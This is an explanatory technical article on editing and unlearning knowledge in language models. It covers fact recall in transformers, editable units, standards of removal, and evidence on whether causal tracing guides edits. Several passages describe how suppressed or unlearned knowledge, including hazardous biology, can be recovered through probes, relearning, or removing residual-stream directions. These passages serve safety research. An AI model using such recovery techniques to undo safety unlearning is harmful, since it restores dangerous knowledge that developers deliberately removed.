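# Choosing which part of a language model to edit when removing or changing what it knows

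## How a language model stores and recalls facts, and which parts can be edited

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Training adjusts its parameters, or weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it computes, and these numbers come to encode many facts. Some of this knowledge is unwanted because facts go out of date, training text includes private and copyrighted material, and some technical knowledge helps people build weapons. Training a new model without the offending text is too expensive to do for every complaint, so researchers look for ways to change the existing model. This work is usually called knowledge editing or unlearning.

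Any method for editing a model's knowledge has to choose which weights to change. The model recalls a fact through a chain of computations which, given the words "LeBron James plays the sport of", ends in a high probability for "basketball". There is no table of facts with a row for LeBron James that someone could delete, so an editor has to disrupt or alter the computations somewhere in that chain.

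### One fact on its way through a transformer

Almost every current language model is a transformer. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and swaps each token for a vector, a list of numbers, from a lookup table known as the embedding matrix. That vector is the start of the token's residual stream, a running total to which every layer of the model adds its output. Each layer makes two additions. Its attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and its MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron) processes each token separately. For token $i$ at layer $\ell$:

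$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + \text{attention}_i^{\ell} + \text{MLP}_i^{\ell}$$

After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the final token's vector with a vector for each entry in the vocabulary. The entries with the largest products get the highest probabilities. Because the stream is a sum, we can talk about one part's contribution and ask what happens without it.

Thousands of people have "James" in their name, so the model has to combine that token with "LeBron" before it can recall which sport he plays. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind traced this process for 1,500 athletes in Pythia 2.8B, a small open model. The first two layers gather the pieces of the name at its last token. The next five MLP layers turn the combined name into a representation of the person, and a linear classifier can identify the athlete's sport from this representation about 90% of the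 time. Attention heads in later layers, especially one in layer 16, then carry the sport to the last token of the prompt, where it raises the score of "basketball".

The same outline holds for other kinds of fact, at least in the older GPT-2 and GPT-J models. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) examined these models with about 1,200 queries each in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, and they describe three steps. Early MLP layers add many related attributes to the vector at the last token of the subject's name. Information about the relation ("plays the sport of") reaches the last token of the prompt. Attention heads at that token then extract the one attribute that fits.

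Enrichment adds facts about the subject regardless of the question, because attention only runs backwards and the vector at "James" cannot depend on a question that comes after it. When Geva and colleagues translated GPT-J's vector for Joe Montana into vocabulary, the top words included "football", "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired". The right answer is seldom at the top, and just before extraction its average rank in GPT-2 was around 1,000. An editor who changes the enrichment stage is therefore working on many facts about a person at once, and one who changes the extraction stage may leave all of them in place.

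Attention heads do more than move information, and some factual knowledge may sit in them rather than in the MLP layers. Geva and colleagues examined cases where attention extracted the answer. In 30% of these cases in GPT-2, and 39% in GPT-J, they found a head whose own weights already mapped the subject to the attribute. The test was approximate because it used raw token embeddings instead of the enriched vectors a head receives.

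Attention heads also have different roles in recall. For prompts about athletes, *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) distinguishes subject heads, which extract attributes of the person whether or not they are relevant, from relation heads, which respond to "plays the sport of" by promoting sports in general rather than the correct one. Mixed heads do both, and the model's answer comes from the sum of all these contributions. This suggests that a model with no remaining information about LeBron James might still name a sport when asked which one he plays, and sometimes the right one.

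Not all models follow this pattern. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, ran the same kind of analysis on 17 models. GPT and Llama models followed the pattern, with early MLP layers contributing most to recall, but in models built on Qwen the earliest attention layers contributed more than the MLP layers. According to *Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates* (2026), leading open models such as GPT-OSS, DeepSeek-v4 and Qwen3.6 replace the single MLP with a pool of smaller ones, called experts, and a router that activates only a few of them per token. In these models, facts are spread across the experts instead of being stored in one MLP.

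### The MLP as a sum

Most of the editable units are easiest to define from the arithmetic of a single MLP layer. The layer has two weight matrices. The first holds one input vector for each neuron, or hidden unit. The neuron's activation $a_i$ depends on how well the residual stream matches that input vector. The second matrix holds one output vector $v_i$ for each neuron, and the layer's output is

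$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

The activations $a_i$ change with every token, while the output vectors stay fixed after training. In the smallest GPT-2 model, the sum has 3,072 terms in each of the 12 layers. Modern models use an extra gate to compute $a_i$, but the sum has the same form.

A term's effect on the prediction is also simple to work out if one ignores the layers above. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, show that adding $a_i v_i$ multiplies the probability of a word $w$ by $\exp(a_i \, e_w \cdot v_i)$, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one, where $e_w$ is that word's vector. So each output vector ranks the vocabulary in a fixed order, and the activation sets how strongly that ranking affects the prediction. For example, one output vector in GPT-2 promotes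 "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "sushi".

Editing a **neuron** means editing one term of the sum. Setting $a_i$ to zero, or erasing the output vector $v_i$, removes the whole term. An editor can also change the input vector, which alters when the neuron becomes active. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) recommends changing both the input and output vectors, because editing only the input vectors leaves the content of the output vectors in the weights.

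A **dictionary feature** is a direction that many terms share. A second model, usually a sparse autoencoder (SAE), learns a large set of such directions from the first model's activations, and ideally each one stands for a recognisable concept. An invented example shows how this differs from a neuron. Let $b$, $c$ and $d$ be perpendicular directions of length one that stand for basketball, Ohio and jazz, and let two neurons have the output vectors

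$$v_1 = 0.8b + 0.6c, \qquad v_2 = 0.5b + 0.9d$$

If LeBron's name gives the two neurons activations of 2 and 1, the layer adds $2.1b + 1.2c + 0.9d$. Deleting the first neuron only cuts basketball from 2.1 to 0.5, and it removes Ohio as a side effect. Subtracting the $b$ component from both output vectors reduces basketball to zero and leaves Ohio and jazz unchanged.

A **low-rank edit** changes a whole weight matrix, but only along one or a few directions. In the simplest case, rank one, every output vector shifts along the same direction $u$, each by its own amount $k_i$:

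$$\sum_i a_i (v_i + k_i u) = \sum_i a_i v_i + \Big(\sum_i a_i k_i\Big) u$$

The layer now adds extra $u$ in proportion to how closely the current activations match the pattern $k$. If $k$ resembles the pattern LeBron's name produces, and $u$ points away from basketball and towards golf, the edit has a large effect on prompts about him and little effect on prompts that produce different activations. The edit changes almost every number in the matrix, though most only slightly.

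These categories overlap. Subtracting the basketball direction from every output vector is also a rank-one edit, with $u = b$ and $k_i = -(v_i \cdot b)$. The two approaches differ in where the direction comes from, since one takes it from a dictionary of concepts and the other calculates it to produce a particular change in behaviour.

A **layer edit** has no such limit. Fine-tuning, or further training, of a layer can change every input and output vector, and therefore the whole sum. At the opposite extreme, an editor can change a **single weight**, which is one number in one of those vectors. An **attention head** is not part of the MLP sum, but it contributes to a similar one, since a layer's attention output is the sum of what its heads add. An editor can delete a head's term or rewrite the matrices that determine what information the head moves. An editor can also change the embedding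 matrix, and *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* mainly argues for doing so.

### Why no unit is clean

Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, a property called polysemanticity, so deleting the neurons that respond to basketball could also affect other concepts. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of $d$ dimensions has at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions but can have many more that are nearly perpendicular. A network can use these for extra features, but they interfere, so activating one feature looks like slightly activating others. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced superposition in very small networks. Given five features and two dimensions, the network represented only the two most important features when all five were frequently active. When the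 features were rarely active, and so rarely interfered with each other, it represented more than two. It remains a hypothesis that this happens in large language models. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that polysemantic neurons can also arise when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* likewise treats superposition as one possible explanation of polysemanticity. Researchers also disagree about how polysemantic the neurons in real models are.

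Mixed neurons cause an editor much the same trouble whatever the reason for the mixing. Deleting one damages the other concepts it helps represent, and if the target concept also runs through other neurons, part of it survives. Dictionary features should help, but superposition limits them too. In the invented example, $b$, $c$ and $d$ were exactly perpendicular, but if they are only nearly perpendicular, subtracting basketball also removes a little of Ohio.

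### Three different jobs

People use "editing", "erasing" and "unlearning" loosely, but a method that works well for one can work poorly for another. Knowledge editing changes a particular fact, which researchers usually write as a triple of subject, relation and object. For example, an edit might change (LeBron James, plays, basketball) to (LeBron James, plays, golf). The edit succeeds when the model gives the new answer.

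Concept removal, or concept erasure, has a wider target and no replacement answer. For example, it might aim to stop a model from producing any correct information about basketball, including its rules, teams and history, while keeping its knowledge of baseball. Removing a rich concept one triple at a time is impractical. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik et al., 2025) gives the example of uranium, where an editor would have to list every relation involving uranium that the model has learned.

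Unlearning a data set began as a privacy problem. When someone withdraws their records, the model should ideally behave as if it had never trained on them. This kind of unlearning aims to remove the influence of certain documents, which may not correspond to any fact or concept. A model that unlearns one biography of LeBron James should still be able to name his sport, because many other documents mention it. In practice, many methods with "unlearning" in their names remove concepts instead. They train the model to do badly on a forget set of texts about the unwanted subject and to stay the same on a retain set of other texts.

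Editing and unlearning have different goals, even when they target the same facts. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) used the same collection of athletes for both. In one editing task, they trained models to answer "golf" for every player of a chosen sport. In the unlearning task, they only lowered the probability of the correct sport, without specifying what the model should answer instead.

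### Where the knowledge is found and where the change goes

Editing methods often locate knowledge in one kind of unit and make the change in another. Gur-Arieh and colleagues look for a concept among dictionary features, which aren't part of the model's weights and so can't be edited directly. They therefore take the MLP output vectors in which those features are strong, remove the features, and put the edited vectors back. They leave the other vectors alone because passing each one through an SAE introduces a small error, and the errors add up. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* similarly uses features to choose what to remove, then applies a filter that limits the change to fewer than 3% of MLP neurons in one Gemma model and fewer than 5% in a Llama model. Guo and colleagues instead identify the MLP layers that look up a fact, then let ordinary training change any weight in those layers. Calling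 a method "feature-based" or "localised" therefore doesn't specify how much of the model it changes.

A run-time intervention leaves the weights alone and alters activations while the model runs, for example by removing the basketball direction from an MLP layer's output at every token. A weight edit makes a lasting change to the parameters. For a simple removal like this one, the two are equivalent at that layer, since removing $b$ from the sum $\sum_i a_i v_i$ gives the same vector as removing it from each $v_i$ before summing. Run-time interventions are more flexible because they can switch on only when a feature is active. But they need extra code, and often an SAE, alongside the model, and they protect only while that code runs, so anyone with a copy of the weights can restore the original model by leaving the code out.

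## Deciding what removal has to mean

Before choosing which part of a model to edit, an editor has to decide which knowledge to remove and how hard it should be to recover. For example, a company that never releases its weights may be satisfied with an edit that anyone with the weights could undo by leaving out a few lines of code.

### Where a concept ends

Suppose an editor wants to remove a model's knowledge of Harry Potter. The characters and plots clearly belong to the target, but wands also appear in older fairy tales and in stage magic. A fall in accuracy on questions about wands counts as efficacy if the editor put those questions in the forget set, and as damage if they are in the retain set. The editor therefore has to draw the boundary before the edit, because drawing it afterwards can make a poor result look good.

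Indirect questions make the boundary harder to draw. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) tested their edited model partly with prompts that never name the books. One asks for a story about a boy who lives in a cupboard under his relatives' stairs and later discovers he has magical abilities. A model that had never seen the books could write that story and might well give the boy a wand.

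*BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning, includes 50 questions that combine Harry Potter with *The Lord of the Rings*. One asks how the One Ring and the Elder Wand reflect the corrupting influence of power. *BLUR* acknowledges that there is no agreed answer for how a model without knowledge of Harry Potter should reply. After gradient ascent, which is further training that raises a model's error on the forget set, one model just repeated the question. It scored 5 for forgetting and 1 for retaining.

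*What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) expresses the problem in probabilities. For a given prompt, let $A$ be the set of answers the editor suppresses, and let $\alpha$ be the highest total probability the edited model may give them. Let $\rho$ be the total probability that a model trained only on the retained data would give them. If $\rho > \alpha$, the edited model cannot match that reference model, because it gives $A$ at least $\rho - \alpha$ less probability. Suppose a model that never saw the books would complete "The wizard raised his" with "wand" 40% of the time. An editor who caps the word at 5% removes at least 35 percentage points of probability that the model would have learned from other fantasy writing. Choosing a smaller $A$ avoids this but leaves the model able to produce more of the content the editor wants removed.

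People who ask for a removal rarely specify exactly what it should cover. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey, considers whether users should submit a concept or a body of text and finds problems with both, since concepts are often too vague and texts vary in quality. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) points out that a convenient forget set can also omit some of the records that taught the model the same fact. If nobody defines what should be removed, the choice of which unit to edit determines it. For example, an editor who deletes a dictionary feature because it is active on Harry Potter also removes whatever else activates that feature, which might include Gandalf's staff.

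### Five standards, from weak to strong

The weakest standard is the **output standard**, which requires only that the model stop producing the knowledge in reply to ordinary prompts. A precise version specifies a list of prompts, a limit on how often the target answer may appear, and a rule for how the model chooses words. The rule matters because models usually pick at random among likely continuations, so an answer that is never the top choice can still appear in one reply out of dozens. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) measured this on news articles. Negative preference optimization (NPO), a gentler method related to gradient ascent, cut the model's score for verbatim recall from 56.3 to 0.3, but its score for leakage across 64 sampled replies fell only from 96.4 to 90.9.

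The **format standard** requires the model to be no more accurate than a model without the knowledge in any question format, whether open, multiple-choice, paraphrased or fill-in-the-blank. For four-option questions, that usually means about 25% accuracy. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (2024) reports that Eldan and Russinovich's model could still answer multiple-choice questions about the books, so it doesn't meet this standard. A tester can only try a finite list of formats.

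The **probe standard** concerns activations instead of answers. A probe is a small classifier that someone trains to read a label, such as an athlete's sport, from a model's activations. The standard requires that no linear probe do better than a guess made without looking at them. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, give this requirement an exact form called linear guardedness. Let $X$ be the activation vector and $Z$ the label. Then $X$ linearly guards $Z$ if no predictor of the form $b + Wx$ has a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction, for any nonnegative convex loss. They prove that this holds exactly when every class has the same mean:

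$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid Z = i] = \mathbb{E}[X] \quad \text{for every class } i$$

So the average activation has to be the same for basketball players, baseball players, and players of every other sport. One direction of the proof follows from Jensen's inequality. A linear predictor's expected loss is at least as high as it would be if each activation were replaced with its class mean. When those means are equal, the predictor would receive the same vector every time, so it can do no better than a constant prediction.

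The condition also yields a method of erasure:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P W (x - \mathbb{E}[X])$$

Here $W$, which previously stood for the probe's matrix, rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. $P$ projects onto the directions that correlate with the label, and $W^{+}$ reverses the rescaling. This edit changes the activations less, in mean squared distance, than any other affine edit that achieves linear guardedness. For a label with two classes, it removes a single direction. A later layer could still recompute the label from other information, so Belrose and colleagues apply the eraser to each layer in turn.

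Two groups can have equal mean activations and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose that, along some direction, the value for basketball players is −1 or +1, equally often, and the value for everyone else is 0. Both groups average 0, so the equal-means condition holds, but squaring the value separates them perfectly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) therefore includes nonlinear probes in its tests of erasure. Reisizadeh and colleagues used a much stronger probe, a decoder trained at each layer to generate whole answers from the activations. RMU, the fine-tuning method that scrambles a layer's activations on forget-set text, had done well against linear probes on hazardous biology, but these decoders still recovered a good deal of information after RMU.

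Reisizadeh and colleagues also prove that a model can meet the output standard perfectly while its activations still contain the knowledge. If some direction in the final activation adds the same amount to every word's score, that amount cancels when the scores become probabilities, so the activation can carry any amount of information along that direction without affecting the output.

The **relearning standard** requires that brief further training not bring the knowledge back. Any model can learn a fact it is taught, so the test needs a fixed amount of training and a comparison. In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) give one pass of training on the forget set to edited models and to a model that never had the knowledge. The edited models improved far more on a measure of how closely their answers matched the originals, which suggests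 that they had retained some of the knowledge. Another option is to train only on other facts, so that the training data cannot supply the answer.

The strongest is the **retraining standard**: the edited model matches one that never trained on the data. Write $\mathcal{A}$ for the training procedure, $D$ for all the data, $D_f$ for the forget set and $\mathcal{U}$ for the editing procedure. Exact unlearning, in the definition that Xu and colleagues give, requires

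$$\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{A}(D), D_f) \overset{d}{=} \mathcal{A}(D \setminus D_f)$$

The symbol means "has the same distribution as". Two training runs on identical data end with different weights, so the definition compares the range of models each procedure could produce. Matching a retrained model's answers on a list of prompts is not enough to meet this definition. *Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) describes an edited image classifier that recognised none of the images in a forgotten class, just like models retrained without that class. But its activations were less similar to those of the retrained models (0.517 on a similarity scale) than the retrained models' activations were to one another (0.800 on average). *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) also gives an approximate version of the definition, which lets the two distributions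 differ by a bounded amount. None of the methods it surveys achieves true forgetting, its term for equivalence to a retrained model.

The probe standard can require a model to know less than it would if it had never seen the data. A model that never read which sport an athlete plays may still represent his nationality, and if nationality correlates with sport, a linear probe will predict the sport better than chance. A very low probe score also doesn't always mean the information is gone. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), an edit pushed a probe's accuracy below chance while the classes stayed separable. If a probe is reliably wrong, someone could recover the information by reversing its answers.

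### How the unit limits the standard

The unit an editor chooses largely determines which standard the edit can meet. For example, silencing a late-layer neuron or dictionary feature that promotes the word "basketball" can at best meet the output standard. The earlier layers still build the same representation of LeBron James, so a probe on those layers would still find his sport.

Erasing the basketball direction from the activations is meant to meet the probe standard, at least for linear probes and in the layers where the editor applies it. If the erasure happens at run time, the weights that produce the direction remain. Changing the MLP layers where the model looks up a player's sport is meant to meet the relearning standard. The editor hopes that later training will then have no intact representation to reconnect to the output.

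A method intended to remove knowledge may only suppress it. Ren and colleagues classify methods by whether their designers intend removal or suppression. They count gradient ascent as removal but conclude that it mostly suppresses, because forget-set material appears to trigger the edited model to answer as if it lacked knowledge. When a forget-set question appears next to an ordinary one, the model often fails the ordinary question too. Ren and colleagues classify edits to dictionary features and to localised parameters as intended suppression. That classification seems hasty for localised edits, since Guo and colleagues chose the lookup layers in the hope of making facts harder to recover.

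### Three attempts to tell suppression from deletion

In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether they could restore removed knowledge by putting a few features back. They fine-tuned a pretrained image classifier on two ten-class data sets, then applied 12 unlearning methods to remove birds from one and gas pumps from the other. Using sparse autoencoders, they found features in the original model that were specific to the target class. Deleting these features cut accuracy on that class by more than 80 points and changed accuracy on the other classes by less than one.

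They then ran each unlearned model and changed the value of every such feature at one layer:

$$\hat{h}_j = h_j^{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha \, (h_j^{\text{original}} - h_j^{\text{unlearned}})$$

Jang and colleagues counted the unlearning as suppression if the later layers then recognised birds again. When they made the change at layer 10, accuracy on the target class returned to more than 80% in both data sets for eight of the 12 methods, most of which had started at or near 0%. For a method that resets whole layers, accuracy stayed at 0% throughout.

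The results are weaker evidence than they look. With $\alpha = 1$ each feature would take its original value, but Jang and colleagues used $\alpha = 10$, which pushes it ten times as far. One of the eight restored methods was retraining from the pretrained model without the target class, and it reached 99.4% on birds. Jang and colleagues attribute this to features that survive from pretraining, which is plausible. But because retraining also scores this high, a high score is not evidence that an unlearning method did worse than retraining from the same starting point. The reset model's 0% is also ambiguous, because its new layers may not respond to the old model's features.

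Lee and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Jang's, devised a test that uses a never-trained model as its reference. They copy an edited model's activations at one layer into the original model and measure how far the probability of the correct answer falls. A score of 1 means it falls as far as it would with the never-trained model's activations, and 0 means it doesn't fall. They tested a small Llama model that had learned facts about fictitious authors and then learned to reply "I don't know" to questions about them. By this measure, the edit had a much larger effect on yes/no questions, where the model scored 0.624, than on every other kind, including names and book titles, where it scored below 0.05.

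Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, avoided the problem of reading activations by using networks simple enough to inspect directly. They trained two-layer networks to recognise when a list of true and false inputs satisfies a Boolean formula, such as

$$(a \wedge b \wedge c \wedge d) \vee (e \wedge f \wedge g \wedge h)$$

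Each bracket is a clause that represents one concept and is satisfied when all its inputs are true. Some first-layer neurons develop large positive weights on exactly the inputs in a clause, so a researcher can see the stored clause in the weights.

Kodama and colleagues removed a clause in three ways, tuning each method until the network failed to recognise the target clause but still recognised the others. The first method was gradient ascent. The second subtracted a task vector, which is the change in weights that extra training on the clause produces. The third was distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate the original without seeing examples of the target clause. They compared the weights that encode the clause before and after removal using cosine distance, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means perpendicular. Finally, they trained the edited networks for up to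 60 epochs and recorded when recognition of the clause returned to 80%.

| Method | Cosine distance from the original clause weights | Median epochs to recover, training on the target clause | Recovery when training only on other clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 to 0.002 | 7 | 46% of runs, median 37 epochs |
| Task vector | 0.004 to 0.017 | 10 | 83% of runs, median 14 epochs |
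| Distillation | 0.989 to 1.013 | 17 | None |

Gradient ascent and task vectors stopped the network from outputting the clause but left its weights almost untouched. Training on unrelated clauses often restored it, and the weights moved almost straight back along the path unlearning had taken. This is unusually clear evidence that a network can pass an output test and still store what it supposedly lost. The distilled networks relearned the clause when trained on it directly, as any network would, but never recovered it from training on other clauses. Distillation has an advantage in this comparison, though, because the student never saw the target clause and so resembles a retrained model. It is unknown how far the result carries over to language models, where many facts share the same weights.

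### Who can reach the weights

The standard an edit must meet depends on what other people can do with the model. When a company offers its model through an API, users can only send prompts and receive text. The company can reasonably use a run-time block, such as the filter in *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024), which gives a fixed reply when a question touches the forbidden subject. Users cannot switch the filter off, but they can try to word their prompts to get around it, so the company needs something close to the format standard.

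Publishing the weights rules out the run-time block and lets outsiders attack a weight edit with probes, further training and their own run-time interventions. Shankar and colleagues describe an attack that removed certain directions from an unlearned model's residual stream without changing any weights. The model's accuracy on questions about hazardous biology rose to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before the unlearning.

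Shankar and colleagues argue that how thorough removal must be depends on the threat. For copyrighted text they consider suppression enough, because the harm comes from the model reproducing it. For memorised personal data they also want the internal representation weakened, since an attacker may be able to test what the model has memorised or retrain it. For hazardous knowledge they require true forgetting. This requirement is most persuasive for models with open weights, because an attacker has unlimited time and the developer cannot recall the copies. For a model that stays behind an API, Ren and colleagues argue that suppression can be enough if it keeps working under the expected conditions of use, though they note that data protection law may require stronger guarantees.

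## Finding where knowledge sits, and whether that shows where to edit

Localisation means finding the part of a model that supplies a fact, such as "basketball" when the model is asked which sport LeBron James plays. It is a natural way to choose which weights to edit, and many editing methods start with it. Several groups have tested this approach since 2023, and edits often work no better in the parts identified by the most popular localisation methods than elsewhere in the model.

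### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, which damages a model's view of the subject and then repairs one activation at a time. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, give an example with the model GPT-J and the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". It takes three runs:

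1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally while the researcher saves every activation. "Seattle" gets a probability of 92.3%.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle". The model can no longer tell what the subject is, and the probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.1%.
3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the researcher overwrites the activation at one token and one layer with its saved clean value. The later layers then compute as usual.

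The score for that token and layer is its indirect effect:

$$\text{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle})$$

Repeating the third run for every token and layer gives a map of the prompt. Meng and colleagues averaged such maps over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. The noise cut the correct answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring a single activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, raised it by 8.7 points. When they restored only MLP outputs, the effect at that token peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Restoring activations in the lowest layers lost its effect when they held the MLP outputs at their corrupted values. This suggests that the early layers matter because they feed the MLPs above them. Meng and colleagues concluded that middle MLP layers recall facts about a subject at the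 last token of its name, and built the rank-one editing method ROME to rewrite one such layer.

A high score means that restoring a part is enough to bring back some of the answer. It doesn't show whether the answer disappears without that part, which is what someone deleting a fact needs to know. Suppose two layers can each supply "Seattle". Restoring either one brings the answer back, so both score highly, yet deleting either one from a normal run changes nothing. If the answer instead needs both layers, deleting one removes the answer, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. *Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines restoration and deletion tests to map a model.

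The results of causal tracing also depend on its settings. Causal tracing is a form of activation patching, which means copying activations between runs and goes by several names, listed in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024). *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2024) found little consensus in the literature on how to do it. Researchers usually restore a window of adjacent layers at once, because restoring one layer alone has a small effect. With a window of ten, the score for layer 5 comes from restoring ten layers, but the score for layer 1 comes from restoring only five, because there are no layers below it. Hase and colleagues point out that this favours layer 5 over the layers before it.

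### Attribution patching and path patching

Activation patching needs a separate run for each part it tests. The smallest GPT-2 has 36,864 MLP neurons, so testing each one at a single token of a single prompt would take 36,864 runs. The computation required grows in proportion to the number of components, and in *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) consider it prohibitive for the largest models.

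Attribution patching, which Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced, estimates all these effects at once. Let $m$ be the model's score for the right answer, $a$ a component's activation in the clean run, and $\tilde{a}$ its activation in the corrupted run. The gradient of $m$ with respect to $a$ shows how fast the score changes as the activation changes, so for a small change

$$m(\tilde{a}) - m(a) \approx (\tilde{a} - a) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

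If a neuron's activation is 2 in the clean run and 0.5 in the corrupted run, and the gradient is 0.3, swapping in the corrupted value should change the score by about −1.5 × 0.3 = −0.45. One clean run and one corrupted run give every $a$ and $\tilde{a}$, and one backward pass gives every gradient. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy) uses the same three passes to score the connections between components as well.

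The estimate assumes the score changes linearly. If the score is flat around the clean activation, the gradient is near zero and the component looks unimportant, even though a larger change would affect the score a lot. Kramár and colleagues found two kinds of failure that make the method overlook important components. They suggest using it to make a shortlist, then checking the shortlist with full activation patching. Overlooked components are a particular problem for removal, since an edit that misses one may leave part of the knowledge in place.

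Path patching tests a single connection. Researchers corrupt only what one component sends to another and leave the first component's other connections unchanged. They can use this to test which MLP layers pass information to the attention heads that extract a fact, as well as which components affect the final answer.

### Does tracing predict where an edit will work?

Hase and colleagues tested the link between tracing and editing one fact at a time. They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew from CounterFact, a data set that pairs each fact with a false replacement. They edited each fact separately at layers from the first to the last, and compared the success of the edit at each layer with the tracing effect there. Their main measure, the rewrite score, is the rise in the false answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise:

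$$\frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

Tracing was a poor guide to where ROME's edits would succeed. Facts with a larger tracing effect at layer 6, where ROME makes its edit by default, were not easier to change there. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative at that layer, at −0.13, and close to zero in most others. In a regression, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

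Those two figures are weaker evidence against tracing than they look. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues' further experiments are more convincing because they left plenty of variation to explain. They tried four editing methods on five goals: inserting a false fact, erasing a true one, strengthening a true one, making the model give the answer it gave under noise, and making it give the true answer despite noise. The layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. The 3.2-point gain came from the last goal, which copies the set-up of causal tracing and has little practical use. For erasure, tracing added at most 0.3 points.

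Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, to check whether their results arose only because facts are spread so widely that every layer is partly the right one. The results barely changed. Their explanation is that an edit in one layer can override information that other layers contribute. As they put it, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." This fits Meng and colleagues' own conjecture that any middle MLP layer could hold any fact. If so, there is little reason to expect tracing a fact to identify the best layer for editing it.

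The broader findings from tracing hold up better. ROME works better on average at the last token of the subject's name than at other tokens. Hase and colleagues compared MLP layers only with each other, so their results don't count against choosing MLPs over attention. Researchers still use tracing to justify that choice. For example, *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (2026), which presents a method for removing everything a model knows about an entity, justifies its focus on MLPs partly with traces of 100 entities.

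However, the rewrite score only measures whether the model's output changes. An edit that overrides a fact from a distant layer can score 100% while the original fact stays in the weights.

### Mapping the lookup stage

Guo and colleagues agree that tracing is a poor guide to where to edit, and they attribute this to the parts it selects. They expected causal tracing and attribution patching, which look for parts that affect the answer, to select many late components that extract a fact. They thought the earlier MLPs that look up the fact would be a better target, because disabling extraction can leave the fact in place.

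They tested this on Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, using a data set of 1,567 athletes in three sports. To find the lookup layers, they trained a probe at each layer to predict the athlete's sport. The probes' accuracy rose sharply between layers 2 and 7 in Gemma-7B and between layers 2 and 8 in the other two models, so they chose the MLPs in those layers. Such probes need a small number of possible answers, which CounterFact lacks, so for that data set they used path patching twice, first to find the heads and MLPs that write the answer directly to the output, and then to find the MLPs that feed those components.

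They then fine-tuned only the chosen components. The sets chosen by lookup, by tracing and at random had the same number of trainable parameters. For comparison, they also trained all the MLPs, and the whole model. These are their results for unlearning every basketball player:

| Components trained | Accuracy on basketball players | Same players, multiple choice | Accuracy on other athletes | General knowledge (MMLU) |
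|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLPs | 0.2% | 11.0% | 99.5% | 61.3% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 99.8% | 61.1% |
| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 100.0% | 60.2% |
| Random | 95.2% | 82.2% | 98.0% | 61.2% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% | 99.4% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 98.5% | 59.5% |

The attribution-patching model never completed a sentence with "basketball", but it selected basketball on most multiple-choice questions. Editing the lookup layers fixed this, and so did training the whole model, judged against the 25% that guessing among the four sports would score. The table is strong evidence against the output-based maps, but only weak evidence that the lookup map is better than no map.

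The methods differed more clearly when Guo and colleagues trained the models to name a wrong sport for individual athletes, using forget sets of 16 and 64 athletes. On multiple-choice questions, the lookup edits produced the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than edits guided by causal tracing or than training the whole model.

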